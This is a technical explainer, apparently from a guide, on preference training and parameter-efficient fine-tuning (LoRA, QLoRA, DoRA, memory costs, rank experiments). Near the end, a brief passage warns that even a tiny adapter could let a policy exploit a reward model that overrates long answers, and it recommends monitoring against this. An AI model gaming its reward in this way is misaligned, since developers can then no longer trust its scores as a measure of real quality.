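The first consideration is the quality of the reward model, because online training amplifies its mistakes. Before committing to a long run, a developer can have people compare about 200 pairs of responses from the current model and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agrees 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only slightly more often than that, so 70% would be good, while 55% would be a reason to stay offline or collect more labels.

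Label noise alone does not determine whether online or offline training is better. In Weng and colleagues' analysis, random label flips at a known rate weaken the online and offline guarantees by the same factor. With 30% of labels flipped, either kind of training needs about six times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. But this result assumes that every new pair gets a new label with its own independent error, which a frozen preference model does not provide. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO collapsed, while DP3O held up slightly better than DPO. When labels are that poor and nobody can collect more, offline training is much safer.

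If compute is scarce, it is sensible to run offline DPO first, then generate one new set of responses with the resulting model and train on those. Swamy and colleagues' experiments show that this single round can help without more human data. If it brings no measurable gain, further rounds are hard to justify. DP3O suits a developer who has the resources for a preference model but no efficient system for generating responses. PPO makes most sense for a team that also has the resources to tune it.

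The age of the data matters because older responses can differ more from what the current model would write. The developer can check this by comparing the average log-probability per token that her SFT model gives to the stored responses and to its own. If the stored responses are far less probable, she needs extra SFT or new responses. Buying pairs from a much stronger model is a poor substitute, as Tang and colleagues' experiment with the finished policy shows, although such responses can still be useful for SFT.

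The benefit of online training also depends on the task. The case for it is strongest in programming and mathematics, where any new response can be checked reliably against tests or reference answers. It is weakest for very short answers, since online training improved the two-word summaries by almost nothing. Online training usually has an advantage in ordinary chat, but the size of that advantage varies a good deal. No policy trained in the comparisons described here had more than 34 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversations and work by AI agents, but they did not test this.

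## Training a small set of parameters instead of the whole model

Updating every weight of the policy takes a lot of memory, whichever preference loss is used. A developer who doesn't have the 112 GB that PPO needs for a 7-billion-parameter policy can't run DPO on it either. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a much smaller set of parameters.

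### Why training needs more memory than running

To run a model, a GPU has to hold its weights. Full fine-tuning stores several more numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. The Adam optimiser also keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next step. Training usually keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights as well, because 16-bit arithmetic would round many small updates away. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises the total:

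| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient in 16 bits | 2 |
| A copy of the weight in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's two averages in 32 bits | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** |

Running the model needs only the first row. The extra memory needed for training was a problem even for small models. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the example of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up only 3 GB, but it could not be trained on a 32 GB GPU with standard software. The four rows add up to 24 GB, and training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients.

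Freezing a weight removes its entries in the last three rows. Computation falls by less. Full training does three large multiplications for each weight matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the error signal back and one to compute the weights' gradients. Freezing the matrix removes only the last, because the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the trainable parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and trained small added matrices, which raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU.

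### Parameters that remain separate

Wang and colleagues divide PEFT methods into two groups. Some train "supplementary" parameters, which are added to the model and are still needed after training. Others train "shadow" parameters, which represent a change to the existing weights. A developer can add these into the weights, so the final model is the same size as the original.

Prompt tuning belongs to the supplementary group. A language model turns each token into a vector, and prompt tuning places a few extra vectors before those of the user's text and trains only the extra ones. They have a similar effect to a written instruction such as "Answer politely", but training can set them to any values, whereas the instruction's vectors have to be those of real tokens. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, 20 extra vectors contain 81,920 trainable numbers.

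Prefix tuning adds learned vectors at every layer. It uses attention, in which each token draws information from earlier ones. Every token has a key, which determines how much later tokens draw from it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Prefix tuning trains the keys and values of imaginary tokens at the start of the text. In a 32-layer model whose keys and values have 4,096 numbers each, 20 imaginary tokens add about 5.2 million trainable numbers.

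The learned vectors take up room that the text could have used, and the model has to process or store them for every request. Hu and colleagues found prefix tuning hard to optimise, and adding trainable parameters did not steadily improve its performance. They suspect the lost room is part of the reason. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) adds that neither method directly changes the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts.

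Adapter modules are small layers inserted between the model's existing layers. A typical one compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers to perhaps 64, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result back to 4,096 and adds it to the original vector. This takes about 524,000 weights. An early design used two modules in each block, which at this size would add 34 million weights to a model with 32 blocks.

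Adapter modules add little arithmetic, but the GPU has to finish each one before it can start the next layer. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium. With one request of 128 tokens, a pass through the model took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design. With 32 requests of 512 tokens, the delay was only 2% to 3% because the GPU had enough other work to do. These figures come from a small model on an older GPU, but a chatbot that answers one user at a time resembles the single-request test, where the relative delay was larger.

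### LoRA

LoRA belongs to the shadow group. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 65,536 entries, or 131,072 together. The full matrix has about 16.8 million, which is 128 times as many.

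This saving restricts which changes training can make. At rank 1, a small case looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first, and whatever numbers the two thin matrices contain, every row of the change is a multiple of a single row. At rank 16, every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows.

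Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, hypothesized that the weight changes needed in fine-tuning mostly have low rank. Earlier researchers had found that pretrained models can learn a task well even when training adjusts them only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. In the GPT-3 experiments, updates of rank 1 or 2 were enough for the tasks tested, although the weight matrices had ranks of up to 12,288. Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the task and the amount of data.

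Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the model at the start behaves exactly as it did before. Both matrices cannot start at zero, as their gradients show. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, then

$$\nabla_B = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top G$$

If $A$ and $B$ both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin. When only $B$ starts at zero, the first update changes $B$ alone, and $A$ starts to change at the second. Some papers swap the letters. *MAP* (2025), for example, writes the change as $AB$ and puts the zeros in the right-hand matrix, which works equally well.

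The factor $1/r$ makes it easier to compare ranks. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 matrices, which on average receive the same first update, so without the factor the initial change would be 16 times as large at rank 16 as at rank 1. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their program ignore the rank.

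After training, the developer can compute $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$. The merged model runs without $A$ and $B$, and has the same size and speed as the original. A trained pair of LoRA matrices, or the full set of pairs in a model, is usually called an adapter. A developer who has kept $A$ and $B$ can subtract the change to recover $W$, then add a different adapter.

### QLoRA

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory holds frozen weights. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced it by storing each of those weights in 4 bits instead of 16:

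1. Split the weights into blocks of 64 and record the largest absolute value in each block.
2. Divide every weight in the block by that value, so that the results lie between −1 and 1.
3. Round each result to the nearest of 16 fixed values and store which one it was, which takes 4 bits.
4. Whenever a layer runs, convert its weights back to 16 bits and do the calculation with those.
5. Pass gradients through the restored weights to the LoRA matrices, which stay in 16 bits and are the only part that changes.

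The 16 values of the 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4) format are closer together near zero. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so with this spacing each value represents about the same number of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08. Dividing by it turns a weight of 0.02 into 0.25, which rounds to 0.246 and converts back to 0.0197. A weight of 0.075 becomes 0.94, rounds to 1 and converts back to 0.08. This error is much larger, but weights that far from zero are rarer.

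Storing the largest value in each block in 32 bits also adds half a bit for each of the block's 64 weights. Dettmers and colleagues round these constants to 8 bits, which they call double quantisation. This lowers the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. They also use paged optimisers, which move the values Adam stores to the computer's ordinary memory when a long text would otherwise overfill the GPU's memory. Together, these measures let them fine-tune a model of this size on a single 48 GB GPU.

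QLoRA changes the model before training starts, even though $B$ is still zero, because it rounds the base model's weights. Li and colleagues cite a test in which another 4-bit method lowered LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about one point. Training the LoRA matrices can make up for some of the rounding error. A variant called LoftQ reduces the error before training by choosing the rounded weights and the LoRA matrices together so that their sum is as close as possible to the original weights.

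Merging the adapter into the model is also less convenient with QLoRA than with plain LoRA, because adding a 16-bit change to 4-bit weights gives a 16-bit model. A developer who wants to run the result in 4 bits has to round it again or keep the adapter separate. QLoRA is still used despite this. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what proteins do.

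### AdaLoRA, DoRA and PoLAR

LoRA normally gives every matrix it adapts the same rank, although some matrices matter more for a task than others. AdaLoRA distributes the rank during training. It writes the change as a sum of separate components,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{s} \sigma_s\, u_s v_s^\top$$

where $u_s$ and $v_s$ are vectors and the number $\sigma_s$ sets the component's size. Training starts with more components than it needs. Every few steps, it removes the least important ones, judged by their size, by how strongly the loss depends on them and by how certain that estimate is. With four matrices and a total rank of 32, LoRA would give each a rank of 8, while AdaLoRA might end with 14, 10, 6 and 2.

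Removing a component is safe only if the others don't depend on it. If two components point in similar directions, their effects may partly cancel or overlap. AdaLoRA therefore adds a penalty to the loss to keep the directions nearly perpendicular. The resulting change still merges into the weights, as in ordinary LoRA.

DoRA, from 2024, separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction:

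$$W' = m \cdot \frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

The division scales every column to length 1, and $m$ holds one trainable length per column. A column (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). To double it, LoRA's matrix product must add exactly (3, 4) to that column, whereas DoRA can change one number from 5 to 10. For the 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, DoRA trains 135,168 numbers, 4,096 more than LoRA. The lengths start at their original values, so training begins from the unchanged model, as with LoRA, and the result can also be merged into the original weights. Computing the column lengths makes each training step slower.

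LoRA may not use all the rank available to it. Li and colleagues report that after LoRA training at rank 32, the changes to LLaMA2-7B had a "stable rank" close to 1. This measure ignores directions that carry very little of the change, so the trained matrices were behaving almost like rank-1 matrices. PoLAR, a variant that keeps the directions perpendicular and trains a small full matrix between them, had a much higher stable rank. It therefore uses more of its parameters, though the extra directions are not necessarily useful for every task.

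### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

The table compares approximate training memory for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA at rank 16 on all of that model's weight matrices has about 44 million trainable parameters, based on parameter counts from Thinking Machines. The estimates use 16 bytes per trainable parameter, 2 bytes per frozen 16-bit weight and 4.127 bits per frozen QLoRA weight, and they exclude activations.

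| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Their gradients | 16 GB | – | – |
| Their 32-bit copy and Adam's averages | 96 GB | – | – |
| LoRA matrices, with everything needed to train them | – | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| **Total** | **128 GB** | **16.7 GB** | **4.8 GB** |

LoRA needs 111 GB less memory than full fine-tuning, and QLoRA needs 12 GB less than LoRA. The second saving is smaller, but it may be enough to fit the run on a consumer GPU. A higher rank adds the same amount of memory to LoRA and QLoRA. At rank 256, the LoRA matrices have 0.7 billion parameters and take 11 GB, which brings LoRA to about 27 GB and QLoRA to about 15 GB. QLoRA then needs more than half as much memory as LoRA, compared with less than a third at rank 16.

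Real training runs need more memory than these totals. This arithmetic gives 3.6 GB for the 4-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but Dettmers and colleagues report 5.0 GB. Activations can also take far more memory than the adapter. In the same example, the LoRA weights took 26 MB, while the gradients of the LoRA layers' inputs took 567 MB for a single sequence. Gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, cut the gradients' share to 18 MB. A developer short of memory should therefore turn on checkpointing before making the adapter smaller.

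Published memory savings are hard to compare because they assume different numbers of bytes per parameter. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The lower figure covers only the frozen weights, at 2 bytes each. The higher figure is only about 7 bytes per parameter; at 16 bytes, it would be 2.8 TB. Dettmers and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes 780 GB, which is 12 bytes per parameter.

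### One base model for several roles

PEFT saves more memory in preference training than in SFT, because several of the models involved can share the same frozen weights. For example, a developer can add a LoRA adapter to a finished SFT model and use the combined model as the policy. Switching the adapter off restores the SFT model, which serves as the reference for the KL penalty and the DPO loss.

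One DPO step then runs each pair of responses through the model twice, with and without the adapter, and computes gradients only for the run with the adapter. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step, as they should be. A prompt-tuned model could also recover its reference model by leaving out the learned vectors, but those vectors usually change its output from the start.

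The frozen weights have to be those of the SFT model. If the developer also used LoRA for SFT, turning off every adapter would give the pretrained model, which is a poor reference. The developer can instead merge the SFT adapter into the weights before preference training, or keep it as a second adapter that stays on for both the policy and the reference. With QLoRA, the reference is the 4-bit version of the SFT model, so the KL penalty measures drift from that version. With LoftQ, the adapter starts with part of the correction for rounding error, so switching it off does not recover the starting policy.

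For DPO on a fixed dataset, sharing the reference model is a modest gain, because the developer could instead compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Online training has no such alternative, since the policy keeps writing responses that the reference model has not scored. PPO gains most, because its value model can be another adapter on the same base, with a final layer that outputs a single number. A reward model trained from the same SFT model can share the base too. For four models of 7 billion parameters, with about 40 million parameters per adapter, the estimate is:

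| | Four full models | Adapters on one base |
|---|---|---|
| Shared frozen weights | – | 14 GB |
| Policy | 112 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | None; the policy's adapter is off |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 0.1 GB |
| **Total** | **252 GB** | **about 15 GB** |

Sharing saves memory but not computation, because each role still needs its own pass through the base. A developer can combine two passes by attaching the value model's output layer to the policy and using one adapter for both. The value model's loss then also changes the policy's weights, so the value model's errors can disturb the policy. A reward model that is larger than the policy or built on a different base still needs its own memory.

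Small adapters also reduce the data transferred in online training, where the program that generates responses needs an up-to-date copy of the policy. If that program already has the base model, each synchronisation has to send only the new LoRA matrices. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that is about 88 MB at 16-bit precision instead of 16 GB.

### Many adapters on one server

LoRA also saves storage after training. A company might want one version of a model for customer service, another for programmers and a third for schools, each trained on different preferences. With full fine-tuning, 100 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 1.6 TB, while one base model and 100 LoRA adapters take up about 25 GB. Hu and colleagues make the same calculation for GPT-3, where 100 adapted models take up 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

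To serve several versions at once, the server has to leave the adapters unmerged. For request $i$, with input $x_i$ and adapter matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$, a layer computes

$$W x_i + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_i (A_i x_i)$$

The first term uses the same $W$ for every request, so the GPU can process a whole batch in one large matrix multiplication. The second term differs between adapters, so it can't be included in that operation. Computing $A_i x_i$ first reduces the input to 16 numbers, so for a 4096 × 4096 matrix the second term takes under 1% as many multiplications as the first. But many small operations use a GPU less efficiently than one large one.

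A merged adapter avoids this delay, but that copy of the model can then serve only one version. Merging therefore suits a server that runs a single version, while keeping adapters separate is better for running many versions with modest traffic each. According to Thinking Machines, the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang can already sample from many adapters in one batch. Li and colleagues describe further improvements, including S-LoRA, which manages adapters in memory much as an operating system manages pages, and FastLoRA, which does more arithmetic to allow better batching and so helps mainly when many adapters are active at once.

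An adapter is a set of changes to one particular base model's weights, and the same changes may have a quite different effect on a newer release. A company with 100 adapters that upgrades its base model has to retrain and test all 100, or keep the old base running until it has.

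## When a small adapter is enough

LoRA saves memory and storage, but early comparisons, including one by Sun and colleagues (2023) cited in the survey by Wang and colleagues, suggested that it produces a worse model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a large body of new text. Rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. However, the LoRA models kept more of their old abilities than the fully fine-tuned ones.

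Biderman and colleagues also examined the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes. Capturing 90% of the variance in those changes took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, as Alderete, Betageri and colleagues note in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes. But full fine-tuning may use many directions only because it doesn't limit the rank of its changes, and a lower-rank change might work as well.

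A gap of a few points between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also come from choosing better hyperparameters for one than for the other. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. They then used the same search to choose both learning rates for one of their two architectures, and the gap shrank to within a margin they had set beforehand.

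### Ranks 1 to 512

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) searched for the best learning rate separately in every condition. It trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The SFT runs made one pass through either Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning.

With high-rank LoRA, loss fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then kept improving more slowly, with each further gain taking more data. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown began. The researchers think an adapter learns less efficiently once the dataset exceeds its capacity. This explanation also fits Biderman and colleagues' results, since continued pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning.

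High-rank LoRA did not match full fine-tuning perfectly. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other. The SFT comparison measures loss on existing answers, which is precise but doesn't show whether two models behave alike when they generate their own.

In some settings, LoRA had a higher loss than full fine-tuning when batches were large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, this gap persisted throughout training, and raising the rank did not help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. Thinking Machines suspect the gap arises because LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their best loss with small batches, so the gap matters mainly to developers who use large batches for speed.

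In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. The researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning added. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise, and worked over a wider range of learning rates. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder collection, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically.

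Hugging Face repeated a small part of Thinking Machines' experiments in a guide to reproducing them with TRL, Hugging Face's training library. A rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B matched the average training reward of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. This is a useful check on a third model family, but training reward does not measure performance on new problems.

### How many bits a reward carries

Thinking Machines had predicted this result with a calculation. In the MATH experiment, the policy generated 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 problems. If each right-or-wrong grade provides one bit of information, the run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits.

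A solution of 1,000 tokens seems to contain much more than one bit, but the policy wrote that text itself. In the policy gradient update, $G = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\, \hat{A}$, the gradient depends on the response and the current weights. Given the policy so far, it reveals nothing about the unknown reward function $R$, because the policy wrote the response before anything scored it. Only the advantage $\hat{A}$ depends on $R$. If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, the data processing inequality gives

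$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\hat{A}) \le \log_2 B$$

where $I$ is the information that the update carries about the reward function and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage. The bound is one bit for a right-or-wrong reward. It falls to zero if the policy always fails, since the advantage is then always the same.

A reward model's graded score has more possible values, so one bit per response is too low a limit for ordinary RLHF. The conclusion largely survives, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of $B$. For the same 320,000 responses, the upper limits are:

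| Feedback on each response | Bits per response | Bits in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 320,000 |
| A score with 256 distinguishable levels | 8 | 2.6 million |
| A score that uses all of a 16-bit number | 16 | 5.1 million |
| One bit for each of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 320 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter could store about 6 million bits, more than training supplies even with 16-bit scores. Real scores are also quite noisy. If noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, a score carries only half a bit about true quality. But the policy may also learn the reward model's errors, so it is safer to use the larger figures when estimating the capacity needed. PPO's separate advantages for each token do not change the limit, because for a given value model they are all computed from the same final score.

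The argument no longer holds when the feedback covers every token. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a model reflect on its finished attempt, then use that reflection to grade each token of new attempts. They point out that the information per response then grows with the response's length. At one bit per token, the run in the table would need an adapter of about rank 60 to store all the information, though much of it would be redundant.

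The calculation suggests that a shortage of parameters is unlikely to cause failure, but it does not show that a rank-1 change can produce the required behaviour or that training will find that change. Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could replicate DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on about 5.3 million responses, but they do not test this in their article.

### Mathematics with 13 parameters

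If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix as follows:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \Big) V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest components of the original matrix. The small matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which determine how the components are recombined. Several weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so there can be fewer trained numbers than weight matrices.

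Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on a set of hard mathematics problems, and several learning rates were tried for each adapter size. The scores are percentages, and the average covers six tests.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
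| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) gave about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. In separate runs on GSM8K alone, reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while SFT reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to use capacity on every detail of a written solution, whereas a reward separates the details that matter from those that don't.

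The size of the gain depends on the starting score, which is uncertain. The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the text but 88.2% in the table. The table's scores for the untrained model and full fine-tuning also come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap between rows. If the starting score is 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points.

How small the adapter can be also depends on the model. Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the necessary knowledge and training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. If so, a tiny adapter is enough to bring out an existing ability but may not be enough to teach a new one.

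Other results for very small adapters are less encouraging. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin et al., 2025) compared about a dozen methods and found that rank-1 adapters and other extreme reductions in parameter count limited mathematical reasoning. The difference in size between 13 parameters and 20 million is only megabytes, so developers rarely have a reason to use the smallest adapter that might work.

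### Failure at high rank

A larger adapter can be much less accurate than a small one. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the Qwen 3 8B base model with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines had seen no such failure on DeepMath problems with the same base model.

Larger batches made the failure begin at a lower rank. Each run went through the problems once, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

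| Method | 64 responses per batch, 674 updates | 128 responses, 337 updates | 256 responses, 168 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

QuanTA builds the weight change from a chain of small arrays, so the change can have a high rank with few trained parameters. Repeating the runs at ranks 64 and 256 with another random seed gave nearly the same results, so the failure was not specific to one seed.

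At the largest batch size, the high-rank runs' accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. Kazakov and Javat call the failure "rank collapse", but these runs had not learned the task before failing, which suggests looking for something that prevented learning from the start.

The learning rate could explain the disagreement. Thinking Machines picked the best rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used $10^{-5}$ for every LoRA run. Even rank 8 reached only 20.3% in their 168 updates, so that rate may have been too low for such a short run. However, Thinking Machines found in their SFT runs that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, so a wrong rate for rank 128 would also be somewhat wrong for rank 8. Both groups set $\alpha$ to 32 and divided by the rank, so the scaling does not explain the disagreement.

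Kazakov and Javat also used different problems, training only on very hard ones, with eight problems per update at the smallest batch size. The base model had no SFT, so it had to learn the answer format at the same time. When all eight answers in a group are wrong and have equal format scores, GRPO gets no training signal. Larger groups gave the policy more chances to produce a correct answer, but doubling the group size to 16 raised the rank-256 adapter's score only to 6.6%.

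They favour an explanation based on the shape of the weight change. Their measure, effective rank, counts the directions that carry most of the change, so a change spread evenly over ten directions has an effective rank of ten. The rank-256 adapter had an effective rank of only 18, but the rank-64 adapter, which worked, had an even lower one of 14. The rank-128 adapter, which failed, had an effective rank of 10. They acknowledge that effective rank alone cannot predict the failure.

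The researchers did not search over learning rates or try longer runs at rank 128, and they accept that tuning each rank separately could shift the boundary. Their result shows that a recipe that works at rank 8 may fail completely at rank 128, but not that high-rank LoRA cannot work in reinforcement learning. Avoiding high ranks loses little in practice, because the low ranks did at least as well in both studies.

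The table also seems to favour DoRA and QuanTA over plain LoRA, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* claims that such adapters consistently beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The full paper reports three-seed averages of 74.4% for DoRA, 75.1% for QuanTA and 73.2% for full fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, so it claims only that the adapters are competitive with full fine-tuning.

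Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, give a general reason to distrust reported gains over plain LoRA. Of the 64 papers on LoRA variants they examined, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, on four kinds of SFT task with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of one another.

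The best learning rates differed much more, by a factor of ten between LoRA and a variant called PiSSA in one test. The curvature of the loss explains part of this. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\frac{\lambda}{2} z^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $z$ is the distance from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $z$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)z$. The steps diverge if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, so the highest stable learning rate falls tenfold when the curvature rises tenfold. Lee and colleagues measured a much higher maximum curvature for PiSSA and two similar variants than for plain LoRA. At a learning rate that suits PiSSA, plain LoRA would learn too slowly and look like the weaker method. It therefore makes sense to tune plain LoRA before trying another method, though these were all SFT experiments and the variants might still differ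 in reinforcement learning.

### What is known about human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from math problems whose answers a program can check. Training on human preferences uses a learned reward, and many answers may be acceptable, so matching full fine-tuning on MATH doesn't guarantee that a small adapter will match it in tone, helpfulness or harmlessness.

The most direct evidence is PERL, a 2024 Google study that used LoRA to train both the reward model and the policy, and compared it with full fine-tuning on seven benchmarks. LoRA performed about as well, trained faster and used less memory. PERL is more relevant to alignment training than another mathematics result would be, because it covers both stages of RLHF.

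LoRA has also worked with PPO. In 2023, Sun et al. (a different Sun from the author of the instruction-tuning study) used the two together to train LLaMA 7B on instruction data. Their model scored better than a publicly released AlpacaFarm model trained with full fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the released model may have been tuned less carefully.

The same group found that removing the KL penalty did no harm on its test set. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues investigated why this might be possible in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026). In short GRPO runs on reasoning tasks, with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, LoRA without the penalty kept its accuracy and trained faster because it no longer needed the reference model's probabilities. The policy diverged further from the reference as the adapter's rank increased.

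Rottman and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the divergence for a one-layer network, and the limit grows with rank. That does not prove that the divergence itself grows, and the limit becomes meaningless once the policy has moved far. They describe their results as exploratory.

A low rank restricts the directions of a weight change but not its size, so it is a poor substitute for the KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. If training 13 parameters is enough to make a model write longer solutions, it may also be enough to exploit a reward model that overrates long answers. It therefore makes sense to keep tracking length and KL divergence, and to use an independent judge, even with a small adapter.

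None of the large comparisons of ranks used DPO, though the information argument gives some guidance. The label on a preference pair carries at most one bit, so the labels on 100,000 pairs carry at most 100,000 bits, far below the capacity of a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. But this limit is less strict than in online training, because other models or people may have written the responses. If the chosen responses all come from a much better model, their text contains information that the policy lacks, and DPO can learn from that too. DPO probably needs a rank between those that reinforcement learning and SFT need for the same number of responses.

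Safety classification is roughly comparable to reward modeling, because both train a model to judge text from human labels. Alderete and colleagues found that the training target could matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training a LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and closed the gap to full fine-tuning. A meaningless sentence of the same length gave no improvement. They tested only small models on a single training dataset, and judging one prompt is simpler than comparing two long answers.

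### Settings for a LoRA run

A developer can set up a first run in five steps:

1. Put adapters on every weight matrix.
2. Start at ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, and also try about three times and thirty times that rate.
3. Choose the rank from the amount of information in the training data.
4. Keep the batch size moderate.
5. Repeat a short run at a higher rank to check for underfitting.

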